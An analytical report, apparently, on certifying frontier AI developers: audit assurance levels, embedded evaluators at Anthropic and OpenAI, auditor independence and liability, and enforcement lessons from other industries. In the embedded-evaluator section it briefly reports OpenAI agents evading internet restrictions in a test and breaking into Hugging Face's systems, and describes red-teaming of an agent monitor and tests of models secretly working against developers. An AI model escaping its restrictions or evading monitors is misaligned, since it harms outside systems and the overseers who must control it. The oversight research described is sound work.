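A three-week test and a three-year inspection can both lead to certification, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Access | Example of a claim it supports | What can escape it | Cost and feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
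| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months with several versions of one system through an interface, plus a little internal information | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Undeclared systems, a gap between written policy and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000; feasible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months with several systems, samples of training and test logs, computing records and interviews across departments | The developer's tests gave the same results when the auditor repeated them, and the developer followed its release rules for this model | Problems outside the sample, undeclared training runs, skilled fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
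| AAL-3, high | Several years with full access to models, training data and internal safety communications, and continuous monitoring | The developer has carried out no undeclared training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion among several parties, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access for several independent teams, tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of hardware | The developer has kept to a restriction, even assuming that it tried to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

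AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and sloppy work, but only the upper levels are meant to catch a developer that tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, though it concedes that some other industries wouldn't call an AAL-1 exercise an audit. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on heavy investment starting soon, and the paper elsewhere calls AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible.

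The network clause covers even models that only the developer's own staff use, but an AAL-2 auditor can check only the models the developer lists and can't rule out unlisted ones. A certifier working at that level should therefore limit the certificate to declared models and print "AAL-2" beside the mark, or customers will assume the auditor checked more than it did.

Expertise and access are bigger obstacles than money to auditing the largest developers, for whom a few million dollars a year is a small expense. The developer controls access, and expertise is scarce. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, told NPR that the whole evaluation field consists of a few dozen organisations.

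### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators have mostly tested finished models remotely, shortly before release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on internet access during an internal test and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

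Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this in his September essay, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier trials, both involving METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved or reach the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

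Anthropic was the first to name a partner. On 18 September it announced that the consulting firm Accenture would test its models and safeguards from inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It also acknowledges that no standards exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it. The arrangement isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that Anthropic promised to name more evaluators within weeks.

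Accenture's independence is open to question because it also has a business arrangement with Anthropic to promote the company's AI tools to other firms. This arrangement seems to violate one of the minimum conditions for independence that more than 100 AI researchers set out in a letter published on the day of the announcement. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the condition is that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer.

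OpenAI followed on 16 November by signing agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes quite different tasks for each. Apollo examines whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, reviews OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave after training. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, mainly helps OpenAI's researchers find faults in training. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, though he calls all four good choices (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

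The published terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that "employee-level" does not describe Transluce's access. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff, who get six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's employees use. They may ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. They can read the models' raw reasoning but may not publish anything about purely internal models, which outsiders know least about. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

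Apollo has more time, with six people working for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Its evaluators can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

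The rules for publication also leave OpenAI with considerable control. According to Apollo's account, quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an employee reveals that a test was skipped, Apollo has a lead but can't yet publish it. Apollo does have some useful protections. It may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which at least shows readers where evidence is missing, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

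Anthropic promised wide access to an evaluator that has commercial ties to it, while OpenAI gave narrower access to evaluators that were mostly more independent. A certifier would need both wide access and independence. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. They would also require the developer to explain any refusal to provide requested information. Transluce hopes for broader access in a follow-up early in 2027, but hasn't settled the details with OpenAI.

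### Who pays the auditor

In most certification schemes, the firm under audit chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that fails too many clients may soon have none. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

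Certain factories in Gujarat had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Researchers randomly placed about half of 473 such factories under new rules for two years. Under these rules, auditors were assigned to factories at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Soon after the auditors left, engineers repeated the measurements at about a fifth of the factories, chosen at random. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

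Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were writing down whatever number would pass. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction among the worst polluters.

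The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Paying auditors from a central fund might do little if nobody repeats their measurements. The factories also faced a regulator that could shut them down. Honest reports on an AI developer would have less effect if nobody acted on them.

The AI arrangements so far copy little of this. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it told AFP that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. METR takes no payment from AI companies, and Transluce takes none for its OpenAI pilot, but refusing a fee still leaves auditors dependent on developers. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with developers'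 employees.

Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the developer to pay the auditor at AAL-3. For the lower levels they recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and limits on an auditor's dependence on one client. Other professions often set such a limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. With a 15% limit, an auditor needs at least seven clients of equal size, which is more than the number of companies that signed the White House accord. Auditors could find the remaining clients among smaller AI companies or in other fields.

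Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman and so has a stake in the matter, raises a related problem in *Schellman CEO* (2026). A firm that helped design a developer's controls may later audit them, and the accord doesn't rule this out. A certifier could forbid it. It could also collect fees from all developers in advance and draw auditors by lot from a list of qualified firms. The draw would have to match auditors' skills to the audit, because a team that can test for biological dangers may know little about network security. But even a draw between two suitable firms would stop a developer from choosing the more lenient one.

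### TRUSTe and Ali Enterprises

TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites could display to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman checked TRUSTe's certified sites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically tested websites for spam and harmful software. He found that 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, more than twice the 2.5% rate among all the sites in his data.

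Edelman argued that the seal attracted dubious sites because they had the most to gain from it. A well-known, honest shop gains little from a seal because people already trust it. If the check is easy to pass, dubious sites will be the most eager to buy one. A rival programme, BBBOnline, checked applicants more carefully, and the sites it certified for privacy were slightly more trustworthy than average. The problem was therefore TRUSTe's lax checking rather than privacy seals in general.

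In 2014, the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against TRUSTe, which had told the public that it re-examined every certified company each year. The commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this review in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled and agreed to pay $200,000. By then the seals had been misleading visitors for years, and visitors could not tell from a website's seal whether TRUSTe had reviewed the company before renewing it.

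In August 2012 the Italian certifier RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes fire safety. On 11 September a fire at the factory killed more than 250 workers, many of whom were trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Walsh and Greenhouse (2012) reported in the New York Times article *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* that RINA had left the inspection to a local contractor.

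A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had set the fire, so the inspectors could hardly have predicted its cause. But an emergency exit has to work whatever starts the fire, and an unannounced visitor could have tried the doors. The number of organisations involved made the failure harder to see. One body owned the standard, another accredited RINA, RINA issued the certificate and a contractor carried out the inspection. A foreign clothing buyer who relied on the certificate was therefore several steps removed from anyone who had been in the building.

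Brundage and colleagues expect AI audits to need subcontractors too, since few organisations can cover every kind of risk. They would make one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit. The Karachi case suggests that the certifier should also send its own people to repeat part of the audit, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

### The certifier's own legal duties

A certifier can register its mark in the United States as a certification mark to stop others from copying it. The owner of an ordinary trademark can license it to whomever it likes, but a challenger can have a certification mark's registration cancelled under section 14(5) of the Lanham Act, the US trademark statute, if the owner "discriminately refuses to certify" goods or services that meet its standard.

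The same provision allows cancellation if the owner fails to control the use of its mark, or if it makes or sells the kind of product it certifies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would risk losing such a mark if they owned it together and put it on their own models. A separate body like the planned Standards Authority would face less risk, though a challenger might still argue that its founders were certifying themselves.

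The rule against discrimination protects only developers that meet the published standard. If the standard required developers to be able to withdraw a model from all users within 48 hours, as the network clause does, a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download could never comply. The certifier could then reject it without discriminating in the statute's sense. Cancellation is also a poor remedy, because a developer that proves unfair treatment can have the mark's registration cancelled but still won't have a certificate. A quick internal appeal would be more useful to a developer that wants to sell next month.

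People who relied on a certifier may also sue it for being too generous. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman had slipped in shoes that carried Good Housekeeping magazine's seal. A California appeals court allowed her to sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation, because the publisher had presented itself as an independent judge of the product and profited from doing so. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's highest court went further, holding that an association that set standards for blood banks and inspected them owed a duty of care to a patient who had caught HIV from a transfusion, although the patient had never dealt with the association.

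Courts have been more cautious about allowing claims for purely financial losses. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold accountants liable for mere negligence to a lender that had relied on their audit but had no contract with them. The judges feared unlimited claims from an unlimited number of people. If a certified model helped an attacker shut down a hospital's computers, someone injured as a result might therefore have a better claim than a bank that lost money in a similar attack. Courts have not settled whether either rule applies to AI certificates, and a claimant would still have to prove that a careful audit would have prevented the harm.

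The prospect of such claims gives a certifier a reason to check properly, but it may also scare off competent auditors, because a single accident with a frontier model could cost far more than an audit firm is worth. Brundage and colleagues propose a legal safe harbour that would protect auditors only if they followed established good practice. This could allow a certifier to survive a lawsuit if it missed a well-hidden fault after a proper audit, but would not protect one that skipped its annual reviews, as TRUSTe did.

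## Refusal to deal as enforcement in other industries

In Gujarat, the state regulator could close a factory that failed an honest audit. Private schemes usually lack that power, but a few are backed by customers or insurers who will refuse to deal with a firm that fails.

The Fair Food Program gets supermarkets and restaurant chains to stop buying tomatoes and other produce from farms that break a code on the treatment of workers. The Bangladesh Accord commits clothing brands to stop buying from factories that refuse to repair dangerous buildings. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects US nuclear plants, and a plant that wasn't a member would reportedly struggle to find insurance. Responsible Care, an environmental programme of the US chemical industry, began without any penalties, so it gives some idea of what happens when nobody refuses to deal with companies that fall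 short of the standards.

| Scheme | Who refuses | What binds them | What triggers refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Food Program, from 2010 | 14 large food buyers | A contract between each buyer and a farmworkers' organisation | Forced or child labour, or other serious breaches that the grower fails to correct |
| Bangladesh Accord, from 2013 | About 200 clothing brands and retailers | An agreement with two international union federations, enforceable by arbitration | A factory's refusal to accept inspection or make repairs |
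| INPO, from 1979 | Insurers, by one account | Their own exposure to claims | Staying outside INPO and its inspections |
| Responsible Care, from 1989 | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |

### Tomato buyers and the Fair Food Program

In the 1990s the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation in Florida, helped prosecutors convict labour contractors who held farmworkers by force, but new contractors kept replacing those in prison. In 2001 the coalition began pressing the companies that bought the growers' tomatoes and were big enough to dictate prices. It could legally do this because the US ban on secondary boycotts doesn't cover farmworkers.

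ProPublica reports that the growers' trade group, the Florida Tomato Growers Exchange, threatened a $100,000 fine for any member that worked with the coalition. It dropped the threat after one member left to win business from buyers like McDonald's and Taco Bell, which had promised to buy from farms willing to join the program. Whole Foods had meanwhile stopped buying from Pacific Tomato Growers, one of the country's largest growers, because of Pacific's past ties to convicted contractors. In October 2010 Pacific became the first grower to sign up. More than 90% of the exchange's growers agreed to join that year, according to the Fair Food Standards Council's *2024 State of the Program Report* (2025).

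The council audits the farms and investigates complaints, while the coalition holds the contracts with the buyers. Each buyer pays a premium, originally a penny per pound, most of which goes to the workers. It also promises to favour growers in good standing and to stop buying from any grower that the program suspends. A suspended grower therefore loses every participating buyer at once. No buyer has to decide for itself whether the grower deserves suspension, and a buyer that kept ordering would be in breach of contract.

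A grower is suspended immediately for forced labour, child labour, or keeping a supervisor who has committed violence or sexual assault. For most other breaches, the grower first gets a plan for correcting them, then probation, and loses its buyers only if it still does nothing. A suspended grower must pass another audit before it can return.

Workers can call the council's investigators at any hour. Between November 2011 and September 2024, they made more than 4,000 complaints. The investigators confirmed a breach in about a third of cases and reached an agreed solution without confirming one in roughly another third. They resolved more than half of all cases within two weeks, which matters because workers may have left for another harvest a month later. Growers can take a proposed resolution to arbitration, but only one has done so.

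The auditors check payroll and housing and interview at least half of the workers present. Some of their visits are unannounced. In each of their first two years in the program, nearly 20% of growers systematically obstructed the auditors, for instance by coaching workers on what to say. To avoid probation or suspension, managers had to hold a meeting with the workers and apologise. Systematic obstruction fell by 85% after the second season.

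The council says audits alone aren't enough, and gives an example from a few years before the program began. Auditors working for the food industry announced in Immokalee that they had found no slave labour on the farms they had visited. The same day, workers escaped through the roof of a truck in which a contractor had been locking them at night. Their employment cards showed they had worked on some of those farms. An auditor might spend a day or two on a farm, but the workers are there all season and know what happens after the auditor leaves.

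The program suspended growers eight times in its first 13 seasons, six of them in the first three, and has suspended none since 2019. It put growers on probation 29 times, most recently in 2017–18. Growers' compliance scores averaged 54 out of 100 on entry, 83 after two seasons and 91 after six. Among the confirmed violations that workers reported, the share in the code's more serious category, which includes violence and retaliation, fell from about a third in 2014–15 to about a tenth in 2023–24. The council has found one case of forced labour, in 2016, at a farm that had hired a supervisor from the program's list of banned people.

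These figures come from the organisation that runs the audits, and they include no comparison with similar farms outside the program. The averages for later seasons cover only the growers that stayed. The number of growers hosting the coalition's training sessions fell from 30 in 2013–14 to 15 in 2017–18, and if the weaker ones were more likely to leave, the average would have risen without any grower improving. The program introduced the threat of suspension together with the complaint line, the training and the premium, so the scores can't show how much of the improvement is due to the threat.

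The council's favourite example has the same weakness. It describes a Tennessee tomato farm whose owners once stormed the workers' housing with guns after workers complained to the Labor Department. The farm now has air-conditioned housing and a proper timekeeping system, but in between it was sold to Jon Esformes of Pacific, the first grower to sign up. A new owner with his views might have made many of the same changes without the program.

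The evidence that refusal made growers join is stronger. ProPublica reports that the exchange dropped its fines when a member chose the big buyers' business over its membership, and that growers followed Pacific hoping to keep their customers. Few farms have signed up where buyers haven't made the same commitment. The program covers only about 50 of the nearly two million farms in the United States, and most of its buyers apply it to just a few crops. Susan Marquis of Princeton University told ProPublica that more growers would join if more buyers refused to deal with farms outside the program. Wendy's and Kroger have stayed out despite protests and shareholder campaigns.

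Florida's tomato growers were also unusual because years of slavery prosecutions had given them a terrible reputation. Refusal to deal is one way to recruit farms, and subsidies are another. The number of growers hosting training sessions rose from 15 to 38 in 2023–24, when the US Department of Agriculture began offering its largest subsidies to farms that joined the program or a similar one.

### Clothing brands and the Bangladesh Accord

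In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had recently approved a factory in the complex. A few weeks after the collapse, clothing brands and two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. About 200 brands and retailers from more than 20 countries eventually joined, and the agreement covered more than 1,600 suppliers, according to Covington (2018), the unions' law firm.

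The Accord's engineers inspected each factory and set deadlines for repairs. If a factory refused to cooperate, the brands that bought from it had to warn it and, if the warnings failed, stop doing business with it. The factory then lost all the signatories as customers. An owner with ten customers might tolerate losing one of them, but probably not all ten.

A factory lost its orders only if it refused to repair faults. If every fault had led to lost orders, owners would have had good reason to keep the engineers away from the worst parts of the building, and workers would have lost their jobs over wiring that an electrician could fix in a week.

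Brands also had to agree commercial terms with their suppliers that made the repairs affordable, because an owner who can't pay for fire doors won't install them, even under threat. The agreement cost brands money, and dropping a cheap supplier was inconvenient, so they had reason to neglect it. The unions therefore needed a way to enforce the agreement against the brands.

A dispute first went to a committee of brand and union representatives with a chair from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Either side could then take the committee's decision to the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, according to The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord*. In 2016 the unions brought two cases there. IndustriALL says the central questions were whether the brands had required their suppliers to meet the repair deadlines and had negotiated terms that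 let the suppliers afford the work.

Both cases ended in settlements, in December 2017 and January 2018, which together covered well over 200 factories. The second brand agreed to pay US$2.3 million, which IndustriALL said would help more than 150 factories make repairs "that were needed years ago", an average of about $15,000 per factory. The tribunal closed both cases on 17 July 2018, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), and UNI Global Union confirmed that the brands had met all the terms.

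The arbitration clause had some effect, because the brands paid after the unions brought claims. But the cases settled without a ruling on what the contract requires, so the next brand could dispute the same points. The tribunal also kept the brands' names confidential, so customers and investors couldn't hold the breach against them, and other brands learned only that two competitors had been caught.

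The settlements show that threatening factories with the loss of every signatory's business was not enough when the owner lacked money. They covered roughly one in eight factories under the Accord, and many of these still had overdue repairs nearly five years after the agreement began.

Many factories made repairs while the threat was in force, but other things changed at the same time. Engineers told owners exactly which columns and exits were dangerous, some brands helped to pay, and Bangladesh's garment industry was under worldwide scrutiny. To isolate the effect of the threat, a researcher would have to compare factories that depended on signatories for most of their orders with similar factories that sold mainly to other brands. If the first group made repairs faster with the same money and advice, the difference could be attributed to the threat.

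### Nuclear plants that insure one another

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 threatened every US nuclear operator, including those not at fault. The companies founded INPO that same year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, notes in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* that the industry gave INPO authority to press individual members for change, although those same members oversee it. Around 2007, the NRC reported that every company operating a US nuclear plant had belonged to INPO continuously, and that it had 27 members. In July 2026, TerraPower became the first company building an advanced type of reactor to join, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

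INPO's inspectors visit a plant, list its strengths and weaknesses and give it a score from one, the best, to four. The public never sees the results. The important audience is the chief executives of other nuclear companies, who have money at stake. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on compensation for nuclear accidents, all reactor owners must contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, so a careful operator may have to help pay for a careless operator's accident.

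*Why is INPO far more effective*, a blog post by the nuclear power advocate Devanney, traces INPO's creation to the moment the companies realized this. Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. If he is right, INPO membership is voluntary in name only, because a US reactor can't legally run without insurance. But no operator has ever left INPO, so no insurer has yet refused to cover one for leaving.

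US reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the accident and more than 90% of the time in the years up to 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The article attributed INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives and to harsh but private peer review, and specifically ruled out costly penalties and public embarrassment as causes. INPO's Jeff Place, however, gave most of the credit to the power companies' staff in an interview for the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

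Running time measures reliability, which overlaps with safety but isn't the same. A plant that keeps breaking down is probably unsafe, but a plant could also raise its running time by postponing maintenance. Since every operator joined INPO, there are no non-members to compare with the members. The improvement coincided with INPO's inspections, but also with new federal rules after the accident and decades of operating experience.

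INPO is weak evidence that insurers and peers can discipline an industry by themselves, since the NRC, a public regulator with the power to close plants, was watching throughout. King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study mainly about the chemical industry, that INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of the cases. An operator that ignored INPO therefore risked action by the regulator as well as the disapproval of its peers. However, in 1991 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no evidence that the NRC used INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

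### Responsible Care without penalties

The chemical industry had a similar crisis in 1984, when a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% a decade earlier, and polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its Responsible Care programme in October 1989 and required all its members to adopt it.

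The programme contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress and sent the results to the association. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but had expelled none by the time of King and Lenox's study. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of expulsions, because it restricts the penalties competitors may agree to impose on one another.

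There were still reasons to expect it to work. The association held thousands of meetings a year where companies could share methods, and a chief executive whose company lagged behind might be embarrassed in front of peers. King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They used the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, which records the chemicals that individual factories emit, to follow 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996.

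Adding up pounds of chemicals would have been misleading, because some are far more poisonous than others. King and Lenox therefore weighted each chemical by the amount that a factory may spill before it must alert the authorities:

toxic emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released ÷ reporting threshold in pounds)

The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. The researchers then estimated what a factory of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and counted a factory as dirtier than its peers if it emitted more than that and cleaner if it emitted less.

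Companies in Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. The second result is less certain, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each company with its own record. That method can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The safest conclusion is that the programme had no detectable benefit and may or may not have made members worse.

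The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the same period, so without non-members for comparison, Responsible Care would have looked like a success. There may well be better reasons to credit the programs for the rising scores on Fair Food farms and the longer running times of nuclear plants, but neither figure has passed the comparison with non-members that Responsible Care failed.

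*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) names three problems that such programmes face. In adverse selection, bad performers join to look better than they are, much as dubious websites bought TRUSTe's seals. Moral hazard arises when a company joins and then stops trying because nobody checks. Free riding means enjoying the industry's better reputation while others do the work that earns it. Expulsion would deter all three only if the expelled company lost something of value, but a chemical company outside the association could go on selling to the same customers.

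The study compared members of Responsible Care with non-members and had no version of the programme with penalties, so it can't prove that penalties would have fixed it. King and Lenox point to INPO as a contrast, but they acknowledge that nuclear power also had fewer companies, less competition and an active regulator. They suggest that penalties work best when informed outsiders impose them. By the late 1990s the association was moving towards outside verification.

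### Conditions for effective refusal

Although the evidence on cause is incomplete, the schemes with better records have several conditions in common that Responsible Care lacked.

A small number of organisations could cut off a large share of the target's business. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers had agreements with nearly a dozen large buyers when Florida's growers gave in, few enough to negotiate with one at a time. The Accord had far more signatories, but all had signed the same agreement and relied on the same inspections, so a factory couldn't play one against another. Nuclear plants have very few insurers to choose from. If a target can easily find another buyer, a refusal to deal mostly changes who buys from it.

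Losing access also has to cost more than complying. Ripe tomatoes won't keep until a grower finds new buyers, and an uninsured reactor has to shut down. The two buyer-led schemes also lowered the cost of complying for suppliers. Fair Food buyers pay the premium for workers' wages, and the Accord's brands had to make repairs affordable.

Outsiders or inspectors must be able to recognise a breach. A locked fire exit, a missing payslip or a field without shade is hard to dispute. A nuclear plant's faults are harder to spot, so INPO sends people who have run plants themselves. Responsible Care's codes were so loose that even an honest inspector would have had trouble finding a company in breach.

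The last condition is a complaint channel that stays open between inspections, which the Fair Food Program and the Accord both have. INPO fits less well, since it relies mainly on repeated visits and on plants sharing reports of their problems. People who complain also need protection, or they will stay silent for fear of losing their jobs. The Fair Food Program bans retaliation, and the Fair Food Standards Council reports that after four seasons its investigators no longer found retaliation on 91% of farms. On the rest, the problem was limited to one or two supervisors, and no worker had been fired.

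## Who could refuse to deal with an uncertified AI developer

A tomato grower that the Fair Food Program suspends loses 14 large buyers at once. A frontier developer deals with many more parties, including thousands of business customers, government agencies, cloud companies, chipmakers, insurers, investors and its own researchers. Any of them could insist on a safety certificate. They differ in how badly and how soon their refusal would hurt the developer, and in how much they themselves would lose by refusing.

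Much of what outsiders know about these relationships comes from Anthropic, which had to describe its customers, suppliers and backers when it filed to list its shares in October 2026. Other developers are exposed in different ways. Google DeepMind, for instance, belongs to a company with its own cloud and chip designs, so a refusal by another cloud company would barely affect it.

| Party | What it controls | How soon refusal would hurt | What the party would lose | Closest thing to a safety condition by late 2026 |
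|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Most of the revenue | Days to months | A model they prefer, and the effort of switching | A safety mark that buyers can look up |
| Public purchasers | Government contracts and the choices of contractors | Up to six months | Tools already built into their systems | Security approval for cloud services |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Computing power and a route to customers | 90 days under one contract, years under others | Guaranteed payments, fees and the value of their shares | None in the reported terms |
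| Insurers | Cover for accidents and lawsuits | At the next renewal | Premiums | Insurance tied to a certificate for AI agents |
| Investors | New capital | Possibly years | A chance to buy the shares | Funding tied to performance targets |
| Research staff | The next model | Months | Unvested shares and sometimes a visa | Demands for outside evaluators |

### Business customers

Anthropic earned $13.1 billion, about 80% of its revenue, from business customers who pay by usage in the first half of 2026. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). A company whose software can already call several developers' models could switch within days. One that has built automated agents around a single model might need months to rebuild and retest them, and the new model might do the job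 worse.

Organising these customers would be harder than organising tomato buyers. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. But their spending is concentrated. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none accounted for more than 10%. Only about 250 customers spent at least $10 million each, so an organiser could approach them one by one.

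Customers may become less free to leave. Anthropic has been offering large customers lower prices in return for multi-year contracts with a minimum spend and no right to cancel. By June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. A customer that signs such a contract can't credibly threaten to leave unless it has negotiated, before signing, a right to end the contract if the developer fails to get a certificate or loses it.

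Buyers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, can already look for one safety mark. It shows that a company is certified under AIUC-1, a standard run by a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, announced that certified companies could display the mark in its public registry of cloud providers' security credentials. Buyers are free to choose companies without it. AIUC's co-founder, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that he hoped the mark would work like SOC 2, a security report that start-ups show to win over large customers. The comparison is encouraging because many large companies ask for SOC 2 even though no law requires them to. But a buyer can't tell from a customer-service agent's mark whether the company that trained the underlying model is keeping a more dangerous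 model in-house.

### What a partial refusal would cost

The following example is hypothetical. A developer earns $40 billion a year, a little more than the $35 billion that Anthropic took in the 12 months to September 2026. Buyers who have promised to avoid uncertified developers account for 30% of that revenue. When the developer fails to get a certificate, half of their spending moves elsewhere for six months. The developer's profit margin on the lost sales is 50%, so it loses

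$40 billion × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.50 × ½ year = $1.5 billion

Suppose compliance costs $0.55 billion, mostly from delayed releases rather than audit fees. A developer that cares only about money will comply if the chance of refusal times $1.5 billion exceeds $0.55 billion. The threat therefore works only if the developer puts the chance of refusal above about 37%.

If the participating buyers move only 15% of their spending, the developer's loss falls to $0.45 billion. That is less than the cost of compliance, so the threat fails even if the developer is certain that the buyers will carry it out. For the threat to work, the buyers would have to move at least 18% of their spending if the developer were certain they would act, and about 73% if it thought there was only a one-in-four chance.

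Buyers can make up for a weak response by staying away longer. In the 15% case, the developer's loss would exceed the compliance cost after a little over seven months. A promise to stay away until the developer is certified is therefore a stronger threat than a six-month boycott, provided the developer believes the buyers will keep it.

The 50% margin may also be too low. A developer that loses a sale saves only the costs that fall with sales, and Anthropic owes much of its $475 billion or more in future cloud spending whether or not customers use the capacity. Its direct cost of serving customers was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion, though it also pays sales fees to partners. At an 80% margin, the weak refusal in the example would cost the developer $0.72 billion, and the threat would work if the developer thought the chance of refusal was above 76%.

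If a customer refuses to deal with a developer that is short of computing power, the developer can sell the freed capacity to other customers or use it for research. Anthropic lists its inability to secure enough computing power among its major risks, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. A refusal would hurt such a company much more in a slump, when no other customers are waiting.

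### Public purchasers

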